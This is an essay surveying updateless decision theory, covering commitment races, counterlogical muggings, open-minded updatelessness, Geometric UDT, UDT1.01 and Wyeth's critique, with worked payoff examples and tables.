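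Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the general danger. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and disregard how a situation arose, as Schwarz recommended doing with the blackmailer. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies, because they make threats whenever threats work, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats from others. Among such agents, the first to commit gets its way. Each agent learns about the others at its own pace, and being "first" depends on how much an agent has learned about the others' commitments before making its own, rather than on clock time.

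The agent is learning a logical fact, which is what the other player's procedure returns. It can learn about this without observing anything, by simulating the other player or by thinking about what somebody in its position would want. Suppose that after a minute's thought the agent realises that the other player may also have considered committing early, and reduces its probability from 0.9 to 0.6. Aggression is now worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−10) = −2.2 and yielding is worth 0.6, so the agent yields. An opponent that foresaw this minute of thought could have been aggressive and gained 3. Before the minute starts, the agent therefore has a reason not to think.

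Two agents who reason alike should arguably see that they will make the same choice, and so compare −10 for mutual aggression with 1 for mutual yielding. But seeing this means learning something about the other player, and an agent that commits after three seconds may not think long enough to learn it.

Well-intentioned agents can still clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying before they have met. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have obtained. Suppose the first system can gain any amount x up to 100, and the second can then gain at most 100 − x/2. The Nash solution gives them 100 and 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution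 gives each about 67. The first demands 100 and the second demands 67. These demands can't both be met, and each system sees the other as a bully it has resolved to punish.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that capable agents wouldn't make such foolish commitments. He replies that the incentive to commit early works against the incentive to think, so they might commit before they are wise enough to avoid the mistake. He also expects software to make drastic and credible commitments more easily than people do, since it may be able to alter its own code. He is not certain that the problem is large. He says that when he first heard of updatelessness he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

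### Ignoring a fact without avoiding it

Soto's post described updateless agents in such a race as scared to learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that this misrepresents the idea. He wrote that when an updateless agent learns something, it responds as its past self would have wanted, so it never has to remain ignorant. He allowed one exception, for an agent facing someone who punishes it just for knowing something, and he thought that person would have to lose by punishing it.

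A version of Good's theorem for policies supports Yudkowsky. An agent that will learn x can choose any policy available to an agent that won't, because it can respond the same way to every x. Under its prior, the best policy that may use x is therefore at least as good as the best policy that may not. This result holds only if other agents react to what the agent would do and not to what it knows. In chicken, for example, an agent could watch the other player and be aggressive whatever it sees. If the other player can tell that the agent will do this, it does best to yield, just as it would against an agent that never looked.

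Soto agreed, and said that the post had exaggerated for the sake of lay readers. Soto thinks the real question is which facts an agent should let its actions depend on, and that no rule answers it for every set of starting beliefs. In the game above, an agent choosing without looking prefers aggression only if it thinks the other player has more than a 5/6 chance of yielding. An agent that puts this chance at 0.9 will therefore be aggressive and one that puts it at 0.8 will yield, but two agents that both put it at 0.9 will crash. An agent can safely learn a fact once it has decided how to handle it, but a bounded agent has to do some thinking to decide.

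They also disagree about how likely capable agents are to avoid this. According to Soto, Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to find ways to coordinate that capture all the available gains. Soto replies that intelligence helps most with tasks whose difficulty stays fixed, such as beating a human at Go. Beating a copy of itself doesn't get easier for an agent as it improves, and bargaining may be more like this, because better reasoners are also better at finding ways to take a little more. This argument makes easy coordination less certain, but it doesn't show that agents will get better at exploitation faster than at cooperation.

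How much the disagreement matters depends on how many facts are dangerous to respond to. According to Soto, unpublished results by a researcher who writes as Diffractor show that updateless policies are fairly easy to compute and do well in the long run if there aren't too many such facts. Soto thinks most deliberation is probably safe, but worries that an agent might commit before finding this out.

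### Making aggression unprofitable

A participant in the same discussion thought a well-designed agent could learn that its opponent had committed to aggression and still not simply give way. It would first propose a fair arrangement, such as a lottery to decide who is aggressive, which gives each player an average payoff of 1.5. If the opponent insisted on aggression, the agent would respond with aggression just often enough to make the opponent regret it.

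If the agent does this with probability s, the opponent gets 3(1 − s) − 10s = 3 − 13s on average, which is less than 1.5 once s exceeds about 0.115. At s = 0.12, the opponent averages 1.44 and would have done better to accept the lottery. Against an opponent that can't be deterred, the agent loses an average of 1.2, whereas it would have lost nothing by yielding. Against an opponent that can be deterred, it gains 1.5 instead of 0. The policy therefore beats always yielding if more than 4/9 of opponents can be deterred.

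Soto asked why an agent would carry out such a threat after learning that the opponent had committed, unless it cared about fairness for its own sake or about how things might have gone. The opponent might also have a policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from its own. The 4/9 condition is a concrete example of the same difficulty, because the agent has to estimate how others will respond before it has thought much about them.

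### Updating on calculations but not on observations

Another participant proposed that an agent be updateless about observations and updateful about calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it would not enter a commitment race by refusing to think about the other player. It still pays in the ordinary counterfactual mugging. It refuses to pay in the counterlogical version, but the participant saw no reason to expect many such cases and was willing to lose some value in them. An agent that expected one could bind itself beforehand, perhaps by building another agent.

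Soto objected that the boundary is unclear. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" that no sharp line separates truths that hold by meaning alone from truths that depend on the world. The proposal's defender answered that an agent can distinguish what it senses from what it calculates. Another reader pointed out that unlimited computing power would reveal every mathematical truth but not how a coin landed.

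These answers disagree in some cases. Suppose the agent reads the parity of a digit of pi on a calculator's screen. Under the first test, this is an observation, so the agent ignores it in the mugging and pays. Under the second, it is a mathematical truth, so the agent uses it and refuses. Even under the first test, the agent could redo the calculation in its head and then refuse, though it could not work out the result of a coin toss that way.

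Soto's other objection is that other agents may not respect the boundary. An agent that always updates on calculations will work out that a committed opponent will be aggressive, and then yield. If everybody updated on calculations, nobody could profit from this, but a single agent that commits early gets 3 from each of the others. The defender replied that an agent can accept such losses. Soto also responded to the suggestion that an agent bind itself, saying it would have to do so before it had thought much, so the commitment might be a bad one.

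An agent that updates on calculations also loses in problems without muggings or bullies. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it works out the prediction, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Following the proposal therefore leads to larger losses if such predictors are common, even if nobody ever runs a counterlogical mugging.

### Updating on everything

Herrmann, a decision theorist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, goes further. According to Soto, he favours updating on everything, including observations, and no longer talking about counterfactuals. In *Coherent Care*, Demski understands him to treat UDT as a correct answer to a question about policies instead of acts. An agent that updates on everything doesn't need to decide which kinds of fact to update on, and it never has to keep following beliefs it has since abandoned.

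In chicken, such an agent yields to a committed opponent, so it gets 0 but never −10. Soto compares it to a gambler who follows the Kelly rule, which limits each bet to the fraction of wealth that maximises long-run growth. These gamblers tend to outlast those who maximise expected wealth, because the latter stake everything on one favorable bet after another until they lose. An updateless agent that commits to aggression likewise stakes a great deal on its prior. However, an updateful agent could lose most of what it has to others who exploit it.

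With the payoffs above, neither kind of agent drives the other out. Suppose agents meet at random, a share c of them always commit to aggression, and the rest are updateful and take turns when they meet one another, averaging 1.5 each. A committed agent then averages 3 − 13c and an updateful one averages 1.5(1 − c). Committed agents do better until they make up about 13% of the population, and worse beyond that. Other payoffs would shift this balance, and Soto considers it unclear which kind of agent real conflicts or AI training would favor.

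However, being updateful doesn't by itself keep an agent out of commitment races. The bullies and cowards in *The Commitment Races problem* choose by their current beliefs, which is why they want to bind themselves before they learn more. An updateful agent avoids this only if it can't make commitments or has some further reason not to make them.

### Agreements that depend on learning

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) at first argued that an agent can easily resist others' influence by not simulating them until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew that argument. The author now claims only that if both sides race and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed method can keep the overlap from leading to disaster.

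A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (March 2026) argues that agents need logical learning to cooperate. The post is about acausal trade, in which agents that can't interact each act on what they expect the other to do. The commenter thinks updateless policies are the best way to use coordination that already exists, such as that between one agent's responses to different observations, but that they don't help agents that have never thought about each other start coordinating. To start, each agent has to let its choices depend on some new computation, which is a form of logical updating.

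The commenter imagines this computation as a contract. Each agent uses its values to decide whether to sign, without working out exactly what the contract will require. Once the agents have signed, the contract can act as an agent and choose a single policy for all of them, which may depend on who signed. In the game of chicken, for example, a contract might use the parity of a digit that nobody has calculated to decide which player yields. Each player's expected payoff would be 1.5, which is more than if both yield.

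In another discussion, a contributor applied the idea to the mugging itself. Suppose one agent knows that a digit is odd, a hypothetical second agent "knows" that it is even, and a third doesn't know. The first has no direct reason to care about the second, which can't exist. But the third has to take both seriously, so if the first wants an agreement with the third, it must also consider the second's interests. This explains how an impossible agent could matter to a real one, but only if the real one already has a reason to keep an agreement with a less informed agent. A fully updateful agent would deny having such a reason.

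The contract also has a familiar problem in commitment races, because an agent has to think about the other signatories before it signs. Soto raised this problem in 2024 in reply to a similar proposal, in which each agent carries out its part of a joint plan once it is confident that the others will do the same. The agents can reach agreement if they all start with enough confidence in one another, or believe that thinking about the plan won't weaken their position. But an agent that starts out fearing exploitation may commit to aggression before it has considered any contract.

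## Recovering from bad starting beliefs

An agent that commits to aggression before considering any contract may have thought a contract too unlikely, or may never have thought of one. Conditioning lets an updateful agent correct the first mistake but not the second, because it only moves probability among possibilities the agent already has in mind. An updateless agent keeps using its prior, so it needs some other remedy for both.

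Philosophers call the second kind of ignorance unawareness, and they call it awareness growth when an agent thinks of something new. For example, a player's awareness grows when they learn halfway through a board game about a rule they had never imagined.

### Revising the prior when a new idea arrives

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin compare two ways for an updateless agent to respond to a new idea. A closed-minded agent ignores the idea and keeps to its original policy. This may be impossible, since the new idea could be a rule that forbids the action the policy prescribes. An open-minded agent revises its prior in three steps.

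1. When its awareness grows, the agent works out what probabilities it should have assigned at the outset to all the possibilities it now has in mind, judging by its present standards.
2. It finds the policy with the highest expected utility under those probabilities, among the policies that agree with what it has already done.
3. It follows this policy until its awareness grows again, and in the meantime it remains updateless about ordinary evidence.

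Their example is a game of chicken in which Alice sees a predictor's move before making her own. She gets −10 if they crash, −1 if only she swerves, and 0 if only she dares. She starts out aware of only one kind of predictor, who foresees her policy perfectly and responds in his own interest. If her policy is to dare whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1. She therefore resolves always to dare.

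Then the predictor dares, which Alice had thought impossible. It now occurs to her that some predictors may be crazy and dare whatever she does. Let p be the probability she thinks she should have given at the start to the predictor being crazy. Always daring is worth −10p, because she crashes into every crazy predictor. Swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1 against either kind.

| p | Always dare | Swerve if the predictor dares | Better policy |
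|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | Always dare |
| 0.10 | −1 | −1 | Equal |
| 0.50 | −5 | −1 | Swerve |

If Alice's principle is to treat the two kinds of predictor alike, p is 1/2 and she swerves. The first row shows that she is still updateless. A normal predictor would have swerved if Alice was sure to dare, so this one must be crazy. An updateful agent would therefore swerve, but Alice dares and crashes, because under her revised prior she gains more from this policy against normal predictors than she loses against crazy ones.

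Others can also exploit open-mindedness. If p is 1/2, a normal predictor can foresee that daring will make Alice think of a crazy predictor and swerve. So he dares, and she loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues use the game to show that an agent can't always both avoid this exploitation and follow the best policy under its revised prior. They define a more defensive version, which keeps the old policy whenever a revision would leave the agent open to exploitation. In this game the defensive version always dares, which is worth −5 by Alice's revised estimate, and they prefer the version that swerves. That seems right if she trusts the revised prior, since the −1 she expects from swerving already includes what she loses to the normal predictor.

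But an open-minded agent might not want to remain open-minded. Thinking again takes computing power, it may lead to beliefs that the agent doesn't now endorse, and others may respond better to a fixed policy that they can easily simulate. Macé and colleagues think such an agent would give up its open-mindedness only if at least one of these conditions held. The third holds for the normal predictor, so the agent is reflectively stable only if it expects to meet few predictors like him.

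Much also depends on how the agent sets its new prior, which the rule leaves open. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities. If Alice thought rain was twice as likely as snow before she heard of hail, she should still think so afterwards. Macé and colleagues find this plausible at first sight but report the objection that a new idea can itself be evidence about the old possibilities.

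### When a calculation brings a new idea

Macé and colleagues leave mathematical uncertainty for later work, so their rule doesn't settle what an open-minded agent does in a counterlogical mugging. Suppose the agent has worked out that the digit is even. If this result counts as ordinary evidence, the agent's prior still gives "even" a probability of 1/2, so paying is worth $45 and it pays. If the result counts as a new idea, the agent asks what probability it should have given "even", judging by its present standards. Since it now has a proof, it may well answer 1, in which case paying is worth −$10 and it refuses. Treating the prediction the same way in Agent Simulates Predictor would cost the agent $999,000.

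One suggested starting point is Pettigrew's account of logical ignorance, in which an agent that works out a logical fact rules out worlds it had considered possible. Awareness growth instead adds possibilities. On Pettigrew's account, the digit is ordinary evidence and the agent pays.

However, a calculation can do both. To calculate a distant digit of pi, the agent may first have to discover a formula that it had never thought of. The formula is a new idea, so the agent must set a new prior that covers both the formula and the digit. At the usual stakes, it refuses to pay if the new prior gives "even" a probability above 10/11. Reverse Bayesianism would keep this probability at 1/2, since "even" and "odd" were old possibilities with equal probability. But the objection to reverse Bayesianism applies here, because a formula that determines the digit is plainly relevant to whether it is even.

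The agent could therefore refuse to pay when finding the digit takes new mathematics, yet pay when it takes only long arithmetic. Nothing in the argument for updatelessness supports this distinction. An agent writing a successor before doing either calculation would want the successor to pay in both cases.

### A prior the agent is still learning

Demski defends a broader version in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He treats the prior as part of the agent's current state. It is the agent's best answer so far to which prior it should use, and the agent can revise it through further thought, even without discovering a new possibility.

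Demski begins with Omega returning every week to ask for money based on the same coin toss. With the stakes used so far, the agent loses $10 a week and would have received $100 a week had the coin landed the other way. (Demski uses $100 and $10,000.) Under the prior, paying has an expected value of $45 a week, so an agent that follows UDT pays forever. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if a digit of pi replaces the coin. Several readers did not feel foolish, and one said the story was no different from a single mugging that asks for a recurring payment. Demski later conceded that the story persuades mainly those who already share his intuition.

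Demski's other example is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will be in Lizard World rather than on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they reward any agent whose policy is to refuse Omega. If the reward is worth R dollars, refusing is worth 0.5R and paying is worth 0.5 × 45, so an updateless agent refuses whenever R is above 45. It keeps refusing even after a lifetime on Earth, when it is certain that it never met a lizard. No-mega, the predictor who rewards those who would refuse Omega, had the same effect, but Demski uses the lizards to make a point about learning. An agent that has to find out what kind of world it is in needs a broad prior, and a broad prior includes many strange worlds. Even at a probability of one in a million, the lizards can control what the agent does on Earth by offering a little over $45 million.

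One reader objected that other worlds might reward the opposite behaviour and cancel out the lizards' influence. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but he still expects an agent whose prior was not designed with this in mind to often respond more to imaginary worlds than to its own. Another reader asked why only UDT should have this problem, since any Bayesian might give up apples in case a god rewards abstainers after death. Demski replied that UDT faces both the god problem and the lizard problem. An updateful agent can dismiss Lizard World by looking around, but nothing it sees before it dies is evidence about the god.

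*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes a condition called Eventual Learning, which would limit the damage from a bad starting prior. Let P_k be the starting prior conditioned on everything the agent has observed up to time k. At time t, the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) grows without limit and never decreases. If f(t) is always t, the agent is updateful. Demski wants f(t) to lag behind t, much as the early stage does in policy selection.

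Suppose time runs in weeks and f(t) is t/10, rounded down. In week 5 the agent learns that the coin landed heads, and Omega asks for its first $10. The agent pays for 45 weeks and stops in week 50, when P_5 becomes its prior. By its original prior, those payments were worth 45 × $45 = $2,025. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent never stops, because in week 500, for example, its prior includes what it learned about Omega in the first 50 weeks but not how the coin landed in week 500. Similarly, the agent would eventually stop paying if Omega kept using the same digit of pi, but not if Omega used a new digit each time.

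This makes the agent unstable, because in week 5 it would want to bind its later self to keep paying after week 50. Demski has an imaginary Bayesian object that UDT departs from ordinary behaviour only for good reasons, and that Eventual Learning makes the agent ignore those reasons. He answers that a reason found in the prior is good only if the prior is good, and adds that an agent with a broad, foolish prior will probably want to rewrite itself anyway. The tiling theorems that he and his colleagues published the following year don't remove this worry, since they show that the agent wouldn't want to change its procedure but take its prior as given.

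The Bayesian also objects that an agent judges its prior to be the most accurate account of the world available, so it has nothing better to switch to. Demski points out that this holds only for rival beliefs that the agent could write out in full. An agent can expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones without knowing what those later beliefs will be.

Demski's main argument concerns a machine that people build to act on their behalf. They have narrowed down their own prior to two candidates but can't tell which is right, though the machine will be able to. If it acted on an even mixture of the two, the result would be a disaster by the standards of one of the priors. So they would want the machine to find out which prior is theirs and adopt it. He thinks anyone who takes up UDT is in the machine's position, since people are still working out which prior they endorse.

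This requires some standard for calling one prior more correct than another, and a coin that has already landed does not have "real" odds of 50%. Demski would call a toss fair if it fits naturally into a series of tosses that come up heads about half the time and show no other pattern he could exploit with his limited intelligence. By that standard, a digit of pi is as fair as a coin to a reasoner who can't calculate it. Once the reasoner can, the digits have a pattern it can exploit. The standard doesn't determine whether the reasoner's earlier or later abilities count, and the answer to the counterlogical mugging depends on which do.

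### A bargain among possibilities

Garrabrant and Diffractor both suggested to Demski that an updateless agent should bargain among the possibilities in its prior instead of maximising a single average over them. This would limit how much a possibility such as Lizard World could influence what the agent does.

Demski gives a rough example with his larger stakes. The agent starts with $500, and Omega will ask for $100 up to five times, based on a single toss. Suppose the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches, which is the Nash bargaining solution when each side gets nothing without an agreement.

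| Times the agent pays | Wealth in the branch that gains | Wealth in the branch that pays | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses, whereas UDT with even odds and money as its utility would pay all five times.

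*Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this into a definite rule. Demski divides the agent's prior into groups of possible worlds, h₁, h₂ and so on, each of which represents a hypothesis. If the groups fail to agree, the agent defaults to π₀, the policy an updateful agent would follow. Otherwise it picks the policy π that maximises the product of the groups' gains over that default:

[E(U | π, h₁) − E(U | π₀, h₁)] × [E(U | π, h₂) − E(U | π₀, h₂)] × …

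Here U is utility and each E is an average under the prior within one group. As a reader pointed out, two losses multiply to a positive number, so the agent must consider only policies under which no group does worse than the default. Demski also suggests giving more probable groups more weight. Nash bargaining usually does this by raising each gain to the power of the group's probability. Splitting a group into two identical halves then leaves the product unchanged.

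How the agent divides its prior can determine whether it behaves updatelessly. In the ordinary mugging, the default policy is to refuse, which has zero value whichever way the coin lands.

| How the worlds are grouped | Gain in each group from paying | Product | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and tails together | $45 | 45 | Pay |
| Heads and tails apart | −$10 and $100 | −1,000 | Refuse |
| Apart, with a second mugging that asks for money on tails | $90 and $90 from paying in both | 8,100 | Pay in both |

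With a single group, the product has one factor, the policy's average utility minus a fixed amount, so the rule is the same as UDT. With a separate group for every world, the agent departs from updateful behaviour only if doing so doesn't lower utility in any world. The last row shows that the agent can still depart from it when its actions after each coin outcome can raise utility in the other.

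The same holds if a digit of pi replaces the coin. An agent pays if it puts "even" and "odd" in one group and refuses if it separates them. The rule doesn't determine which mathematical questions should divide the groups, so someone must decide. The rule also needs a probability for each parity within a group, and an agent that has finished the calculation no longer has one unless it goes back to earlier beliefs. *Geometric UDT* can stop an unreasonable hypothesis from dominating the agent's policy, but it doesn't supply the sensible early beliefs about mathematics that logical inductors lack.

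### Puppies and rainbows

Demski's own groups are hypotheses about what people value. A powerful machine knows that people want the universe filled either with puppies or with rainbows. Its prior gives each an even chance, and it will find out which is true within seconds of starting up. Puppies are harder to make, so a universe of puppies is worth 90 to people who love puppies, while a universe of rainbows is worth 100 to people who love rainbows. If each group of people cares only about its own world, the best policy under the prior is to make whatever people turn out to love, which is worth 95 on average, so UDT learns people's values without difficulty in this case.

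It fails if the hypotheses are what Diffractor calls nosy neighbours. A nosy puppy-lover also values puppies in the world where people love rainbows. This could matter even if that world doesn't exist, because somebody might simulate it, or because mathematics contains a description of it.

| Policy | Value if people love puppies | Value if people love rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
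| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people love | 90 | 100 | 95 |

UDT now makes rainbows even when it is certain that people love puppies. Under Geometric UDT, the default is to make what people love. Any change that improves the outcome under one hypothesis worsens it under the other, so no bargain can improve on the default, and the machine makes what people love.

Demski notes that the policy a bargain produces is always the best policy under some prior, although not the one the agent actually holds. He calls this the fair prior. In this example, it gives puppies a probability of 10/19 instead of 1/2. Under the fair prior, all three policies in the table tie at about 94.7, so making what people love is as good as the other two.

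One reader thought that always making rainbows was correct, because if it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, the option that takes fewer resources is better. Demski answered that if people do love puppies, the policy is a catastrophe they could have avoided, and that Geometric UDT is better by their true values whichever those are. The second claim doesn't quite follow from the table, because people who love rainbows get 100 under Geometric UDT and would have got 200 from a machine that always made rainbows. Demski can guarantee only that the outcome under each hypothesis is no worse than it would be with an updateful machine. He and the reader disagree about whether this guarantee is worth giving up 5 units of expected utility.

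The rule also fails when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to policies. No policy can then do better under one without doing worse under the other, so at least one factor in the product is zero for every permitted policy, and the agent is indifferent among all of them. A broad enough prior will contain such pairs. Demski suggests bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that almost certainly includes the right one, but he hasn't worked out how to choose the coalition.

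### What a learner can be guaranteed

One can ask for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior, instead of repairing the prior. In learning theory, a learner has no regret over a class of environments if its average utility in each eventually gets arbitrarily close to that of the best policy for that environment. It may do badly for a long time at first. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tries to find an updateless procedure that meets this kind of standard.

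The class of environments can't be too broad. Suppose a learner must learn a yes-or-no property of 20-bit strings. If the property could be anything, the learner must see all 1,048,576 strings before it knows every answer. If it knows that the property is the value of one of the bits, ten random examples will nearly always show which bit it is.

The usual descriptions of UDT allow the environment to depend in any way on the agent's whole policy. This includes an environment that rewards one policy and punishes every other, however slight the difference. With ten binary observations and two possible actions before each, the agent has 1,023 situations to cover, so the rewarded policy is like a password of 1,023 bits. An agent that guesses wrong learns only that one guess was wrong. No procedure does well in all such environments, and *UDT1.01* attributes the lack of progress on UDT to this.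 Examples such as the mugging hide the difficulty because whoever states the problem has put everything the agent needs to know into its prior.

A related difficulty comes from traps, which are actions the agent can't undo, such as drinking poison. An agent can't safely try things out if any unfamiliar action might be a trap, so proofs that a learner will do well usually assume few or no traps. Facts that others can exploit are traps too, and the unpublished results that Soto attributes to Diffractor assume that there are few of them.

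If an updateful agent meets 100,000 problems and 100 of them are muggings that each cost it $45 in expectation, it loses an average of 4.5 cents per problem. This average shrinks towards zero if no more muggings follow. If one problem in ten is a mugging, the agent loses an average of $4.50 per problem forever. Even a single harmful fact can keep causing losses forever if Omega returns every week to ask about the same digit. Demski's version of the assumption covers this case by limiting how much one branch of possibility can depend on another in total. He accepts that nothing in reality enforces the limit.

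### Whose beliefs to follow

Diffractor's procedure is a version of UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time. It assumes that changing the agent's response in one situation has the same effect on the chances of later observations, regardless of what the agent would do in other situations. This assumption rules out the environment with the password, but it also greatly reduces the number of quantities the agent has to track. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* describes a further reduction. The table gives the approximate number of quantities for two actions and ten binary observations.

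| What the agent keeps track of | Quantities |
|---|---|
| How its whole policy affects every observation | A number with 312 digits |
| How each response affects every other situation | 2,100,000 |
| How each response affects its present expected utility | 2,000 |

The last row suits an agent with limited computing power. Such an agent may learn from experience that keeping secrets is generally helpful, without working out which situations it helps in.

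Diffractor took this idea from infra-Bayesianism, a theory associated with Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent considers a set of environments and judges each policy by the worst of them. After an observation, the agent keeps two extra numbers for each environment: the probability of reaching its current situation, and the amount that the other situations contribute to expected utility. For example, suppose a light turns red half the time, and the cases where it doesn't contribute 10 to expected utility in environment A and nothing in environment B. On red, a cautious action is worth 6 in either environment, and a bold one is worth 4 in A and 8 in B. An agent that looks only at what follows red compares worst cases of 6 and 4 and acts cautiously. When the agent includes the extra numbers, the cautious action is worth 13 in A and 3 in B, and the bold one is worth 12 in A and 4 in B. The worst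 cases are now 3 and 4, so it acts boldly, as it would have planned to do before it saw the light.

In Kosoy's setting, this makes the agent's later choices agree with its earlier plans. It doesn't cover an agent whose calculations change its opinion of what its actions affect, because the agent's earlier and later selves then disagree about the environment itself. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* proposes that such an agent use different beliefs for different effects:

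- For ordinary effects on the future, it uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on what has already happened, which work through predictors, it uses the beliefs of the past self who would be affected.
- For effects on cases that didn't occur, it uses the beliefs of its latest self who did not yet know how things would turn out.

A fourth term corrects for mistakes that the past self could foresee its later self making.

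Under the third rule, when Omega asks about 1,000,527,353 in the counterlogical mugging, the agent should go back to its beliefs from just before it found the factor 7. By then it had ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as factors and gave the number an 18.1% chance of being prime. Paying was worth $9.90 under those beliefs, so the agent pays. The answer is less clear if knowledge arrives gradually. Suppose a logical inductor's price for "the digit is even" rises from 50 cents to 80, then to 95, and finally to $1. Paying is worth $12 at 80 cents and −$4.50 at 95 cents, and the rule doesn't determine which of these stages is the last at which the agent "did not know".

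An earlier self's wishes don't bind the agent absolutely. The ordinary effects of an action can outweigh a promise if they turn out to matter far more than the earlier self expected. Diffractor also claims that a logical inductor eventually comes to believe it's better to think longer before deciding, for the same reason as in Good's theorem. The claim requires that the agent not expect committing to an action now to be worth more than its later self would estimate the action to be worth. Diffractor calls this the most dubious assumption. The assumption fails if an opponent can see a commitment but can't predict a later choice, or if the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong.

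These claims lack full proofs. Diffractor announced ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but Diffractor's index lists only five. The method for consulting an inductor's early beliefs was also not enough to connect a logical inductor to the procedure.

A commenter on Demski's defence thinks nobody can be perfectly faithful to a prior and also learn, and would therefore follow the prior about physics but learn about logic. In the theory of Formal Computational Realism, this becomes a no-regret condition on logical facts. The commenter believes this condition implies something like Eventual Learning but has not yet proved it. In the muggings, such an agent would presumably come to behave like one that updates only on calculations.

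### Consistency carried too far

Wyeth (2025) bases a general objection to UDT on the conflict between a prior and learning. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* starts from arguments for Bayesian reasoning that appeal to consistency, such as the Dutch book argument. Wyeth accepts consistency as a standard for someone who has thought hard about a problem. But an entirely consistent agent can still be wrong. Accumulating evidence normally corrects such errors by bringing reasonable people with different priors into agreement.

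UDT requires more consistency, because the agent must act now as it would once have committed to acting, and this removes that means of recovery. It is also unclear how early a point of view the agent should adopt. If others might have studied its code before deciding whether to create it, it has a reason to choose as if from before it existed, when it would have known nothing about the universe. Wyeth thinks that being updateless about logic as well makes matters worse, because an early mistake in mathematics may lead the agent to follow a stupid strategy forever. One example is the agent that kept contradicting a correct program because it gave the program a 49% chance of being right.

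Followers of UDT can answer that the agent learns well in most situations. One of Demski's readers imagined two envelopes, one holding $100 and the other costing whoever opens it $10,000, with a long calculation to show which is which. Under UDT, an agent with time for the calculation does it and opens the right envelope, while an agent without time opens neither, since a random choice would lose $4,950 on average. Neither agent has to update its prior. The first agent opens the right envelope because it believes from the beginning that the $100 is in whichever envelope the calculation names. An agent with a false belief about what the calculation shows would open the wrong one.

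They can also answer that a reasonable prior would give little weight to lizards or broken calculators. Wyeth accepts that this is possible and would be fascinated by a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent has become intelligent, but nobody has produced one.

In the meantime Wyeth prefers an agent called Son of EDT, which starts with EDT and chooses its commitments using everything it currently knows. If it expects a counterlogical mugging tomorrow about a digit it hasn't calculated, it commits to paying. It doesn't try to recover the commitments that a more ignorant self would have made. Wyeth concedes that it may bind itself foolishly if it can rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, though it might have to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to bind itself. It also isn't reflectively stable, and could end up with a policy that is very hard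 to understand.

Wyeth expects Son of EDT to do well in problems like Newcomb's if it anticipated them, and thinks it is reasonable to ask no more than that. In Nesov's original mugging, the agent learns about the game only after the coin has landed, so Son of EDT keeps its $10 unless a broader commitment already covers the case.
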